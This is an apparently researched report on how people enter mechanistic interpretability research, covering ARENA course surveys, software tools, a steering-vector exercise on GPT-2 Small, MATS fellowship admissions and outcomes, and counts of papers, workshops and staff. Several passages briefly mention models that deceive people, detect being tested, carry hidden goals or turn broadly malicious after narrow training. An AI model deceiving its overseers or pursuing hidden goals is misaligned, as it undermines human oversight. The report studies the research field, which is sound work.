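Mechanistic interpretability has been part of the course since at least its second run, when ARENA taught it alongside reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good actions) and large-scale training. More recent cohorts have also studied evaluations, which test a model's behaviour and abilities from the outside. ARENA received 571 applications for the course that began in May 2026, and 26 people finished it. On average, their rating of their own ability in interpretability rose from 3.7 out of 10 before the course to 6.3 afterwards, and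 their confidence that they could identify a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9. These are self-ratings given at the end of a course the participants enjoyed, so they are weak evidence of skill.

Participants estimated that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks, compared with estimates of 3.2 and 3.5 weeks from earlier cohorts. Better AI tutors may have made solitary study quicker, but several people also found that week too fast, and some said they finished only about half of it. One participant said the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. If many learners need that support, free exercises alone will help fewer people than their quality suggests.

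The cohort included people from neuroscience, particle physics and epidemiology, the kinds of scientists that interpretability is supposed to attract. But ARENA advertises mainly to people who already know about AI safety, and it selects applicants partly by how likely they are to work on it. Eight of the 26 participants were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had those offers before it began. Most participants were therefore probably already heading into the field, though the course may have kept some of them from giving up.

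### What the software makes possible

The best-known AI companies keep their largest models private, but others release models whose weights anyone can download. TransformerLens lets a newcomer load one of these models in one line of Python, run a prompt, and read or change the activity at almost any point. A typical beginner's task, from a set of exercises with solutions, is to give GPT-2 Small the words "The cat sat on the" and find which earlier word one attention head attends to most at the final "the". This takes only a few lines of code, whereas without such a library the newcomer would first have to learn how the model's own code is organised.

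TransformerLens is best for models of up to about 9 billion parameters, although by September 2025 its developers were testing a version for larger ones. nnsight suits larger models, and its developers host some of them on their own computers, so a user can run experiments on a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 from a laptop. At two bytes per parameter, that model's weights take up 810 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least eleven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

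Neuronpedia is a website where people can produce attribution graphs, which map the features that contributed to a model's answer and how those features influenced one another. Without programming, users can study the graph of a small model's answer, guess how the model reached it, and change the prompt to test the guess.

Released sparse autoencoders save newcomers the most computing power. Training one on a large model means collecting the model's activations on a huge amount of text, but using a finished one requires only running the model and looking up which features are active. Nanda recommends them especially for exploring a strange behaviour when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for.

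A first project needs only modest hardware. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. A 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each and usually needs a rented graphics processor. Nanda suggests starting on Google Colab, which provides a processor through a web browser, and renting one later, because Colab becomes limiting.

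### A first experiment, step by step

One exercise in Nanda's guide is to use a steering vector to make GPT-2 Small write more cheerfully. It also requires paid access to a larger language model, which costs very little for a job this size.

The newcomer first asks the larger model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. They run each prompt through GPT-2 Small and save its activations halfway through the model, where it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. They average the lists from the happy prompts, average those from the sad prompts, and subtract:

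v = (average for happy prompts) − (average for sad prompts).

Suppose the lists had only three numbers, the happy average was (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), and the sad average was (0.5, 1.1, 0.5). Then v = (1.5, −0.1, 0). Anything the two sets of prompts share, such as being short English sentences, contributes equally to both averages and cancels out, as the third number does here. Because each average covers 32 prompts, the oddities of any single prompt hardly matter.

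The newcomer then gives GPT-2 Small a neutral prompt and, while it writes, adds v multiplied by a strength c to the activations at the same layer. If the activations for a token were (1.2, 1.0, 0.4) and c is 0.5, they become (1.95, 0.95, 0.4), which is close to the happy average. Finally, the larger model rates how happy the text sounds with and without steering, and the steered text scores higher if the exercise has worked.

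A newcomer can do all this in a day and also learn how easily such results mislead. If most of the sad prompts happened to mention hospitals, v would partly be a direction away from hospitals. Disturbing the model in any direction might also raise the score, so a careful experimenter repeats the test with a random vector of the same length. Nanda gives the example of a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The researchers who proposed it thought it worked through a meaningful direction, but later work found that a random vector did just as well, because any vector that large broke the model. Nanda also insists that people who want others to use their steering vector must show that it works better than asking the model to be cheerful.

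### Did easy entry make the field grow?

The materials made interpretability easier to try. Someone can now spend a few evenings on it and find out whether they like it, which would have been hard in 2021 without a job at the right company. This has very likely brought in more people.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The best available series, applications to ARENA, fell from about 330 for its fifth course to about 280 for its sixth, then rose to about 370 and 571. The rise may reflect the general growth of interest in AI safety, or interest in the other subjects ARENA teaches. ARENA's reports count only people in the classroom, and many more may have used the exercises at home. The early researchers with documented careers mostly came through jobs, fellowships and personal contacts, although some started before most of this material existed.

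Ease also can't be the whole explanation, because ARENA participants preferred interpretability to a subject that was easier to learn. In the course that began in January 2026, 15 of 29 participants chose interpretability as their favourite part and four chose evaluations. They thought interpretability would have taken them twice as long as evaluations to learn on their own. In the next course, nine of 26 chose interpretability and one chose evaluations, even though their confidence in evaluations had risen more. So easy entry probably mattered mostly because it let people pursue an interest they already had.

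### The risk of small, tidy puzzles

If the easiest problems are also the neatest, easy entry may attract people who like neat problems and reinforce that preference. The 2022 list gives this objection some support. Of its 64 problems rated A, 25 involve looking for particular features in a language model or measuring simple facts about its neurons, and nine involve small networks trained on tasks such as sorting a list. The reinforcement learning category is closer to alignment, since it includes networks that have learned the wrong goal, but none of its 22 problems is rated A.

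Nanda has become one of the sharper critics of such work. He warns newcomers about three fads, all of which he contributed to. He no longer recommends the first, studying small networks trained on arithmetic, although it produced his best-known result. He thinks researchers have established that such networks can sometimes be understood, and doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real models. The second is identifying circuits. He thinks finding another one is no longer enough, because researchers who had found one often didn't know what to do next. The third is papers that make minor improvements to sparse autoencoders or apply them to something just to see what happens. He says he often meets newcomers who work on older topics because they have caught up on the literature without realising that the field has moved on.

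Courses can also spread fads. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that ARENA's interpretability exercises should cover areas of active research. This keeps the course from teaching topics researchers have abandoned, but when researchers crowd into one method, the next cohort learns that method.

Beginners can get stuck on details even when their topic is worthwhile. Nanda describes people who find one random anomaly and keep investigating it. He recommends stopping every hour or two to ask whether they are still learning, changing approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a different project after two days. He also tells people to be most suspicious of their most exciting results, since most true results are dull.

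The objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Beginners then had little choice but to practise on toy problems, because the models they could study did few things that mattered for safety. Newer models can deceive people or detect that they are being tested, and researchers train others to have hidden goals, so beginners can practise on something closer to the real problem. Nanda's suggested first projects now include detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, and studying models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. In early 2026 ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, with exercises on the same kind of malicious model. Its next cohort most often asked for programming with AI agents, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and more on AI control, which aims to keep a model from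 doing harm even if it is misaligned.

The exercises probably still select for people who enjoy taking small mechanisms apart, since those people are the most likely to finish them. Nanda tells readers motivated by safety to look at other subfields before settling, and says AI control and scalable oversight are neglected compared with interpretability. One ARENA participant asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability now that the industry's priorities have changed.

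## Fellowship admissions and alumni surveys

A fellowship offers more than a course like ARENA's because it gives each newcomer a mentor, a research project and the money to work on it full time. MATS, the fellowship that Jesse Hoogland and Paul Riechers went through, publishes unusually detailed figures on who applies, who gets in and what they do afterwards. In its call for the summer 2026 programme, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years.

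### From application to extension

Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory. Those who advance then apply to particular streams, in which one or more mentors lead projects on a shared agenda. In summer 2026, a language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest, and mentors ranked the remaining applicants they wanted (MATS, 2026).

MATS's *Summer 2026* explains that successful applicants do 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps them plan the work and get unstuck. They usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 fellows in summer 2025 went on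 to an extension.

Fellows finish much of their research in the extension. Those in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that they had only started to build momentum during the ten weeks of the main programme. About three quarters of them later published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code.

Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, selects his own differently. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes his process that winter. Applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and sent him their progress. He admitted 30 of them to a five-week online course, where they watched him do research live, discussed papers and programmed in pairs. The last two weeks were a research sprint, and he chose ten people to continue, mainly based on how well they did in it. Another 14 sat in on the course knowing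 that they could not go further.

MATS's choice of mentors largely determines how many people can work on interpretability. For winter 2024–25, twelve advisers from across AI safety rated mentor applicants out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

### How many people apply, and how many places are in interpretability

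In summer 2022, its first full-scale programme, MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Since then applications have grown much faster than places:

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 44% of fellows |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 23% of fellows |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | No breakdown |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 planned | 8 of 34 empirical streams |

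The applicant figures for 2024–25 and summer 2025 come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the number of summer 2025 fellows comes from MATS's *Summer 2025*.

MATS's page for summer 2026 lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but not the number of applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis on a separate website, counts 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. Of these, 804 reached the stage of applying to streams, mentors ranked 189, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. The 126 offers are close to the 120 fellows listed on MATS's page, so the figures are probably about right.

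Interpretability was at its most prominent in the winter of 2023–24, when more than half of the fellows' final talks involved it and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues thought this share was too high. They estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so a programme training some 60 people at a time could unintentionally shift it towards one kind of research. They planned to give more places to scalable oversight, AI control and evaluations.

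The share of fellows in interpretability had roughly halved by the next winter. Yet 24 researchers applied to mentor in it, more than in any other area. MATS accepted seven of them (29%), compared with 31 of the 62 applicants from all other areas (50%). The drop therefore reflects a decision by MATS and its advisers rather than a loss of interest.

The summer 2026 figure is harder to compare. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts streams, which differ in size, and leaves out Nanda's stream because he selects his fellows separately. The label "mechanistic interpretability" has also become looser. Nanda now tells applicants that his fellows, like his team at Google DeepMind, may simply read a model's written reasoning if that suits the problem.

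### Would the fellows have come anyway?

In winter 2023–24 Rocket and colleagues asked new fellows what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS had not existed. 24% said they would have researched alignment on their own and 13% with a mentor, so up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway. Another 21% would have worked for a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. One fellow named Astra, a fellowship that ran in Berkeley at the same time.

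The other 63% were not necessarily additional entrants. The question was about a single winter, and someone who spent it at a technology company might have moved to safety the next year. The question was also about MATS, not interpretability, and someone MATS brought into the field might have come just as readily to work on evaluations.

The summer 2026 applications to MATS suggest that most people who applied to interpretability streams would also have considered other safety research. Of the 804 people who reached the stage of choosing streams, 604 applied to at least one interpretability stream and 699 applied to at least one stream on testing models for dangerous capabilities. At least 604 + 699 − 804 = 499 people therefore applied to both, which is more than four in five of the interpretability applicants. Some of them may still have strongly preferred interpretability, since applying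 to an extra stream takes little effort and MATS sets no limit. The count also excludes Nanda's applicants, who are likely to be the keenest on the subject.

Admission also favours people who are already close to the field. In 2023–24 MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had taken an introductory alignment course, and wanted a career reducing catastrophic risk. It encouraged others to apply too, and now says no safety experience is necessary. But in the 2026 analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference.

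Interpretability mentors want different people than other mentors do, which is some evidence on the other side. The analysis of the summer 2026 streams estimated how each of an applicant's scores affected the chance that a mentor would rank them. For interpretability streams, mathematics mattered most. A mathematics score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of being ranked by about 3.2, which would raise a 7% chance to about 19%. For streams on dangerous capabilities or AI control, mathematics made little difference. The analysis concludes that control mentors were less likely to rank mathematicians, but its own table shows a slightly positive effect. Mentors in the interpretability streams ranked only 41 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

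If the pattern is real, a mathematician or theoretical physicist may be more likely to get a place in interpretability than in any other area of empirical safety research. Such a person could be an additional entrant to the field even if they applied to every stream, because no other stream would have accepted them.

MATS's central scoring may be turning some of these people away. Mathematics counted for only 7% of the score that decided who could apply to empirical streams (a fifth of the 35% given to technical ability). MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 applicants who came through Nanda's separate process. The central score would have stopped 14 of them, but mentors ranked eight of those 14.

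### What alumni do afterwards

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so MATS reported that 78% were working on alignment.

Of about 157 alumni, 72 replied, and 78% of those (56 people) worked on alignment. Because more than half did not reply, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left the field are harder to reach. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to work on alignment as those who did, the share would be about 57%.

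The figure for capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful) is even weaker, because the survey's 1.4% is one person. MATS first published 7%, then found that two of the five people it had counted belonged to later cohorts and two more had replied too late for the analysis. Counting the late replies, there are three known cases among the 157, and there could be more among the people who didn't reply.

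A follow-up of the spring 2024 extension is smaller but more informative about interpretability, because those fellows came from the winter cohort in which interpretability was most common. Of the 36 people in the extension, 18 responded about five months after it ended. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three had no job, and one had joined a leading AI company in a technical role outside safety. MATS had already selected these fellows as promising, accepting 36 of the 50 who applied for the extension, so fellows who stopped after ten weeks may have left the field more often.

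MATS analysed 106 of the 123 replies to the 2025 alumni survey, but the published results are too inconsistent to rely on. MATS writes that between 50% and 80% or more of each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, while its table gives between 83% and 100%. Across all cohorts, the table puts 101 of the 106 respondents at safety organisations and 86 at leading AI companies. Both totals can be right only if most respondents were counted in both columns, for example because they were on a company's safety team, and other records make it hard to believe that so many alumni worked at these companies. MATS also writes that alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but the table shows 32 mentions of skills, 30 of a stronger CV and 24 of connections.

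MATS now states on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It earlier put the share working in safety or security at about 80%. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated the 75%, and security is a broader category than alignment research. But the figure is close to the 2024 survey's, which makes it less likely that most of the people who didn't reply to it had left the field.

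None of these surveys separates interpretability fellows from the others, so they can't show whether people who came for interpretability stay in safety. If 40% of alumni had worked on interpretability, an overall figure of 78% would fit with 60% of them staying and 90% of everyone else, or with 90% of them staying and 70% of everyone else. The 2024 survey offers only a hint, in MATS's note that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among the alumni who planned to continue in research.

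MATS could probably answer this from data it already has. It knows which stream each fellow joined, and many researchers' current jobs are public.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

Even a complete survey would not show how much difference the fellowship made. People apply to MATS because they want to work on AI safety, and mentors choose those most likely to succeed at it. Many of them would have entered the field without help. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. They answered in hindsight, but this suggests the group was already strongly committed.

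Some alumni credited MATS with changing their path. One wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Among respondents, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is weak evidence that the program made a difference.

One way to estimate the fellowship's effect is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If, for example, 75% of fellows and 55% of those applicants were working in safety two years later, the effect would be about 20 percentage points rather than 75. MATS has published no such comparison, though it had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026 alone.

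Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out would be fairer than one might expect, because the selection process is not very good at predicting who will do well. In three recent cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Many applicants who narrowly missed out were therefore probably as able as some who got in.

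The fellowship can also influence applicants it rejects. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda writes that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed his research task so much that it convinced them to pursue a research career. If this is common, comparing fellows with rejected applicants would understate the programme's effect, since some of that effect would appear in both groups. Alumni surveys would also miss the people whom interpretability recruited this way.

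### Jobs for junior interpretability researchers

Fellows can stay in the field only if someone employs them or funds their work. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people across AI safety for MATS about whom they wanted to hire. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced people who could run many experiments in sequence, using each result to choose the next. They also set a very high standard for software engineering. Few organisations wanted more people whose main strength was original ideas about alignment.

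This is fairly encouraging for someone trained in interpretability, where short experiments are the norm. But a member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the team most needed managers, and that research engineers also mattered more than the interviews implied. The commenter added that one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without engineers who could solve very hard problems. A physicist who has just finished a fellowship is unlikely to be a manager or an engineer of that kind.

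MATS's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 showed the shortage of experienced people even more clearly. Organisations had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired mainly people who could already work alone. They found research taste, the ability to pick a promising question and drop a poor one, the hardest quality to teach. Several interviewees expected AI to take over much of routine experimental work within two to five years, which would reduce demand for the kind of junior researcher they had wanted in 2024.

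Employers trusted a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with a candidate far more than interviews, credentials or even publications, and a fellowship gives candidates someone who can make that recommendation. But some employers found a three-month project too short to tell whether a candidate could work independently.

The interviews don't cover interpretability jobs separately, but the winter 2023–24 cohort shows how wide the gap can be between being judged employable and being hired. Mentors thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. In its follow-up of the extension, MATS found that most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but it found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. A third of those who answered were working independently, which is often precarious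 because it depends on the next grant.

If posts and supervisors are this scarce, a new entrant doesn't always increase the number of researchers. A newcomer who gets a job may displace another capable candidate, and then the field gains only the difference in ability between them. Training also takes up researchers' time, and 95% of mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own research.

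## Counts of papers, workshops and researchers since 2022

Counts of papers, workshop submissions and research staff in mechanistic interpretability have all risen steeply since 2022. They cover more of the field's growth than fellowship records, which cover only a small part of it. The counts can't show how many of the researchers are new to AI safety, partly because established academics began using the name for work they were already doing.

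### Papers that use the term

Searching a publication database for "mechanistic interpretability" gives the narrowest count. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence", a name for the wider field, returned 1,963 publications for 2024.

A database search like this misses most of the work. In July 2024, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, held a one-day workshop on mechanistic interpretability that accepted 93 papers, four times as many as the search found for the whole year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that databases don't cover blogs and forums, where much of the research appeared, and that many people do similar research without using the term.

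Broader searches return irrelevant papers, because biologists and engineers also talk about mechanisms. PubMed, a medical database, returned a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain cancer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka therefore preferred to search Scopus for papers and preprints that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". That count also rises quickly after 2020. Their exact figures need some caution, because they report that Web of Science held only 24 matching papers in April 2025, but their yearly figures add up to 35.

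*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) counts papers by subject, whatever their authors call them, using the submission tracks of ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing. The track for interpretability and analysis grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than the other large tracks in the comparison. The track includes studies of models' behaviour as well as their internals. Still, academics were already publishing dozens of papers a year on how language models work when Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020.

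### Workshop submissions and attendance

The main workshop on mechanistic interpretability has run three times, and its submissions have more than doubled each time:

| Workshop | Submissions | Rule on papers sent elsewhere | Accepted or attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | Could be under review, but not already published | 93 accepted |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | Could be under review at NeurIPS | Over 600 attended |
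| ICML 2026 | 801 | Could already be accepted at ICML | Room for about 200 posters at the venue |

The attendance figure comes from the organisers' proposal for the 2026 edition (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). The 2026 workshop accepted some papers as online posters for lack of space at the venue, so the number of posters on display is a poor measure of how many papers were good enough to accept.

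The workshop's rules changed in ways that favoured growth. In 2024 the workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted. In 2025 it promised an "expansive view" of what counts as furthering the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025)), and in 2026 it invited papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026)).

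People also submitted more papers each. About 6% of submissions in 2024 came from people who were first author of more than one, compared with 19% in 2026, when one person was first author of six. The share of papers with a single author rose from 9% to 24%. AI systems can now run experiments and write up the results, which probably explains part of this. The programme chairs rejected 59 of the 2026 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references.

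These changes can't explain all of the growth. Even if the two groups never overlap, removing every single-author paper and every paper by a repeat first author from the 2026 total of 801 leaves 57%, or about 457 papers, more than three times the full 2024 total. Submissions to the large AI conferences were also growing roughly exponentially, so part of the increase reflects the general growth of AI research.

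The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) has met yearly since 2024. NEMI (2025) lists 75 posters. The 2026 meeting received over 100 submissions and had nearly 300 attendees, which its hosts called significant growth without giving earlier totals (Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026)). It was open to anyone interested, whatever their experience, so the attendance figure includes people who were only curious.

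### From forum posts to conference papers

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most of this research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared the findings would help developers build more powerful systems. Others wanted more contact with academics.

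In 2023, reviewers at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted two papers of this kind. One was Neel Nanda's study of the small network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to get unseen sums right, a sudden change known as grokking. Nanda and his co-authors measured the rotation method developing gradually inside the network before its answers improved. This offered an explanation of grokking, which already puzzled machine-learning researchers, whether or not they cared about AI risk.

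The other paper, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang's team found that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. GPT-2 Small is a real language model, though a small one, and the team could test each part of this circuit by changing its activity.

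Publication mattered because universities judge doctoral students largely on papers at conferences like these. A student who spent four years writing forum posts would have had trouble getting an academic job, so a supervisor could hardly recommend it. Supervisors also need publications to win grants and promotion.

Established researchers also had students to attract. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who had noticed that people about to start doctorates were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves write, partly as a joke, that established researchers adopted the name because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." The pizza refers to university clubs where students discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals.

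*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) called the workshop a "lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy as an academic field. The workshop published no formal proceedings, so students could present unfinished research there, get comments and still send the paper to a main conference.

But academic publishing gives researchers little reason to work on safety specifically. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that conferences accept interpretability papers for a new method alone, without asking whether anyone could use the findings. Reviewers may even dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. A doctoral student who follows these incentives can have a successful career in interpretability without testing whether a method detects a deceptive model.

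### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The number of researchers in the field depends on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word:

| Meaning | What it covers | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | A linear probe that nobody has checked by changing the model's activity |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's activations or weights | Tests that look only at a chatbot's answers |
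| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that formed around Olah's work and the alignment forums | The same experiment by a language-processing academic outside that community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | AI research with no interpretability in it |

Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. Even the induction-head explanation would fall short, because it covers only one step in how a model continues ABABA. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns the copied information into a prediction.

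The cultural meanings can lead to odd classifications. In his 2022 guide, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper in which David Bau's group edited facts in a language model, but he classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, concluded that the difference seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

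### Two communities and the complaint about rediscovery

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from language processing, trace the confusion to two groups that developed separately. Academics in language processing were studying how neural networks represent grammar by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and the ACL conference added a track for it in 2020.

Olah's study of circuits began in computer vision, where it was new. When his team and its followers moved to language models in 2021, other researchers were already analysing those models' neurons, attention heads and internal representations. Many of those who moved didn't know about this work, and popular guides for newcomers began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

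Probing drew some of the sharpest complaints. Language-processing researchers had used probes for years, for example to detect a word's grammatical role, and had learned how misleading the results can be. In badly designed experiments, a probe could appear to extract more information from random representations than from a trained model's. Researchers had therefore developed baselines and simpler probes. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov complained that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including better baselines.

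Newcomers also credited activation patching to Bau's group, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language-processing researchers had worked on sparse representations well before sparse autoencoders became popular.

The complaint was largely fair, but the newcomers did add to earlier studies. Those studies had described what individual attention heads do, and the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Both sides also contributed to the separation, since the newcomers didn't read the venues where academics published, and many academics didn't know that a community was growing on forums and chat servers.

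The two groups have since mixed. Saphra was a panellist at the 2024 ICML workshop and is on the senior programme committee of NEMI (2026). Wiegreffe co-organised the NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability (NeurIPS, 2025). BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* includes work on sparse autoencoders, the method that Anthropic's researchers had popularised. The term "mechanistic interpretability" has also returned to computer vision, where Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised the workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, a leading conference in that field.

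This is good for the science but makes growth hard to interpret. Suppose 200 academics study the internals of language models and 20 of them call their work mechanistic. If another 100 adopt the name and 30 newcomers join and use it too, a search for the term would show more than sevenfold growth, from 20 people to 150, but the field would have grown by only 15%.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community, many of whose members came from other fields, with much of the growth in interpretability research, so existing researchers relabelling their work probably doesn't explain all of it. Separating newcomers from people who changed labels would require looking up what each workshop author had published before. This would be tedious rather than difficult, because author lists and publication records are mostly public.

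### How many people work on it

Counting staff avoids the problem of labels. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), compared with about 300 in his 2022 estimate. McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each.

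He names interpretability as one of the three largest categories, along with the safety of large language models and a miscellaneous group. Adding up the entries for organisations still active in 2025 gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
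| Everything else | 110 | 18% |

Interpretability ranks second by staff and evaluations third. The ranking is uncertain because McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. He counts 40 people at Anthropic, all under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. He counts 30 at Google DeepMind, all under the miscellaneous group, although Nanda's interpretability team works there.

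The figures for earlier years are even less reliable, because McAleese assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. On that assumption, interpretability had 40 people in 2021, all at Anthropic, then 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024. The count nearly doubles in 2024 only because six of the ten interpretability organisations on his list were founded that year.

The same assumption puts the whole technical field at 386 in 2022, which would make the growth by 2025 about 56% instead of 100%. Both figures are uncertain, because the estimate of 300 left out organisations he added later, and the estimate of 386 uses sizes that many organisations hadn't yet reached in 2022.

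The total for 2025 is probably too low. A reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that McAleese might be missing enough people to raise the total by 50 to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

Universities are the list's largest gap for judging interpretability as a way into the field. It includes only two university interpretability groups, led by Max Tegmark and David Bau, with 17 people between them. In the same year, one regional meeting in Boston had 75 posters. Academics who move into interpretability and stay at a university are likely to be missing, even if their work is useful for alignment. People who spend only part of their time on safety research are also hard to count this way. The list doesn't record what people did before, so it can't be used to distinguish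 a physicist who came for interpretability from someone who moved from another kind of safety research.

### Did academics take up the safety aims?

Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language processing in spring 2024, of whom about 39% worked on interpretability or analysis themselves. Almost everyone, 133 of the 138, considered such research important. Respondents could give several reasons:

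| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding what models can and can't do | 90% |
| Explaining models to their users | 66% |
| Making models more trustworthy | 59% |
| Making models more capable | 50% |

None of these popular reasons concerns preventing a catastrophe or controlling systems more capable than people. Trustworthiness overlaps with AI safety in a broad sense, but it also matters to a company that wants a reliable translation tool. Half the respondents valued interpretability partly because it could make models more capable, which some people in alignment consider dangerous. Others valued it as science, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

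The survey suggests that most academics in language processing had ordinary scientific and practical motives. It is weaker evidence about the people who took up mechanistic methods, because it covered all kinds of interpretability and reported no separate results for them. Respondents also said why the research matters, rather than what they hoped to achieve with their own. The sample leaned towards doctoral students (41%) and included only five full professors.

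The New England posters suggest much the same. Of the 75 titles from 2025, four refer to alignment, safety, hidden backdoors or attacks on models. Three are about translation, two about models of proteins and one about generated music. Titles are a crude guide, since a poster about controlling how a model generalises could well be motivated by safety. But if most of the presenters had come to work on alignment, more of the titles would probably mention it.

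These meetings have covered safety from the start. NEMI (2024) included a panel on how mechanistic interpretability could help keep AI safe and beneficial. The 2026 panel discussed how interpretability and the natural sciences could help each other, though other talks that day covered making AI safer and monitoring what models are thinking.

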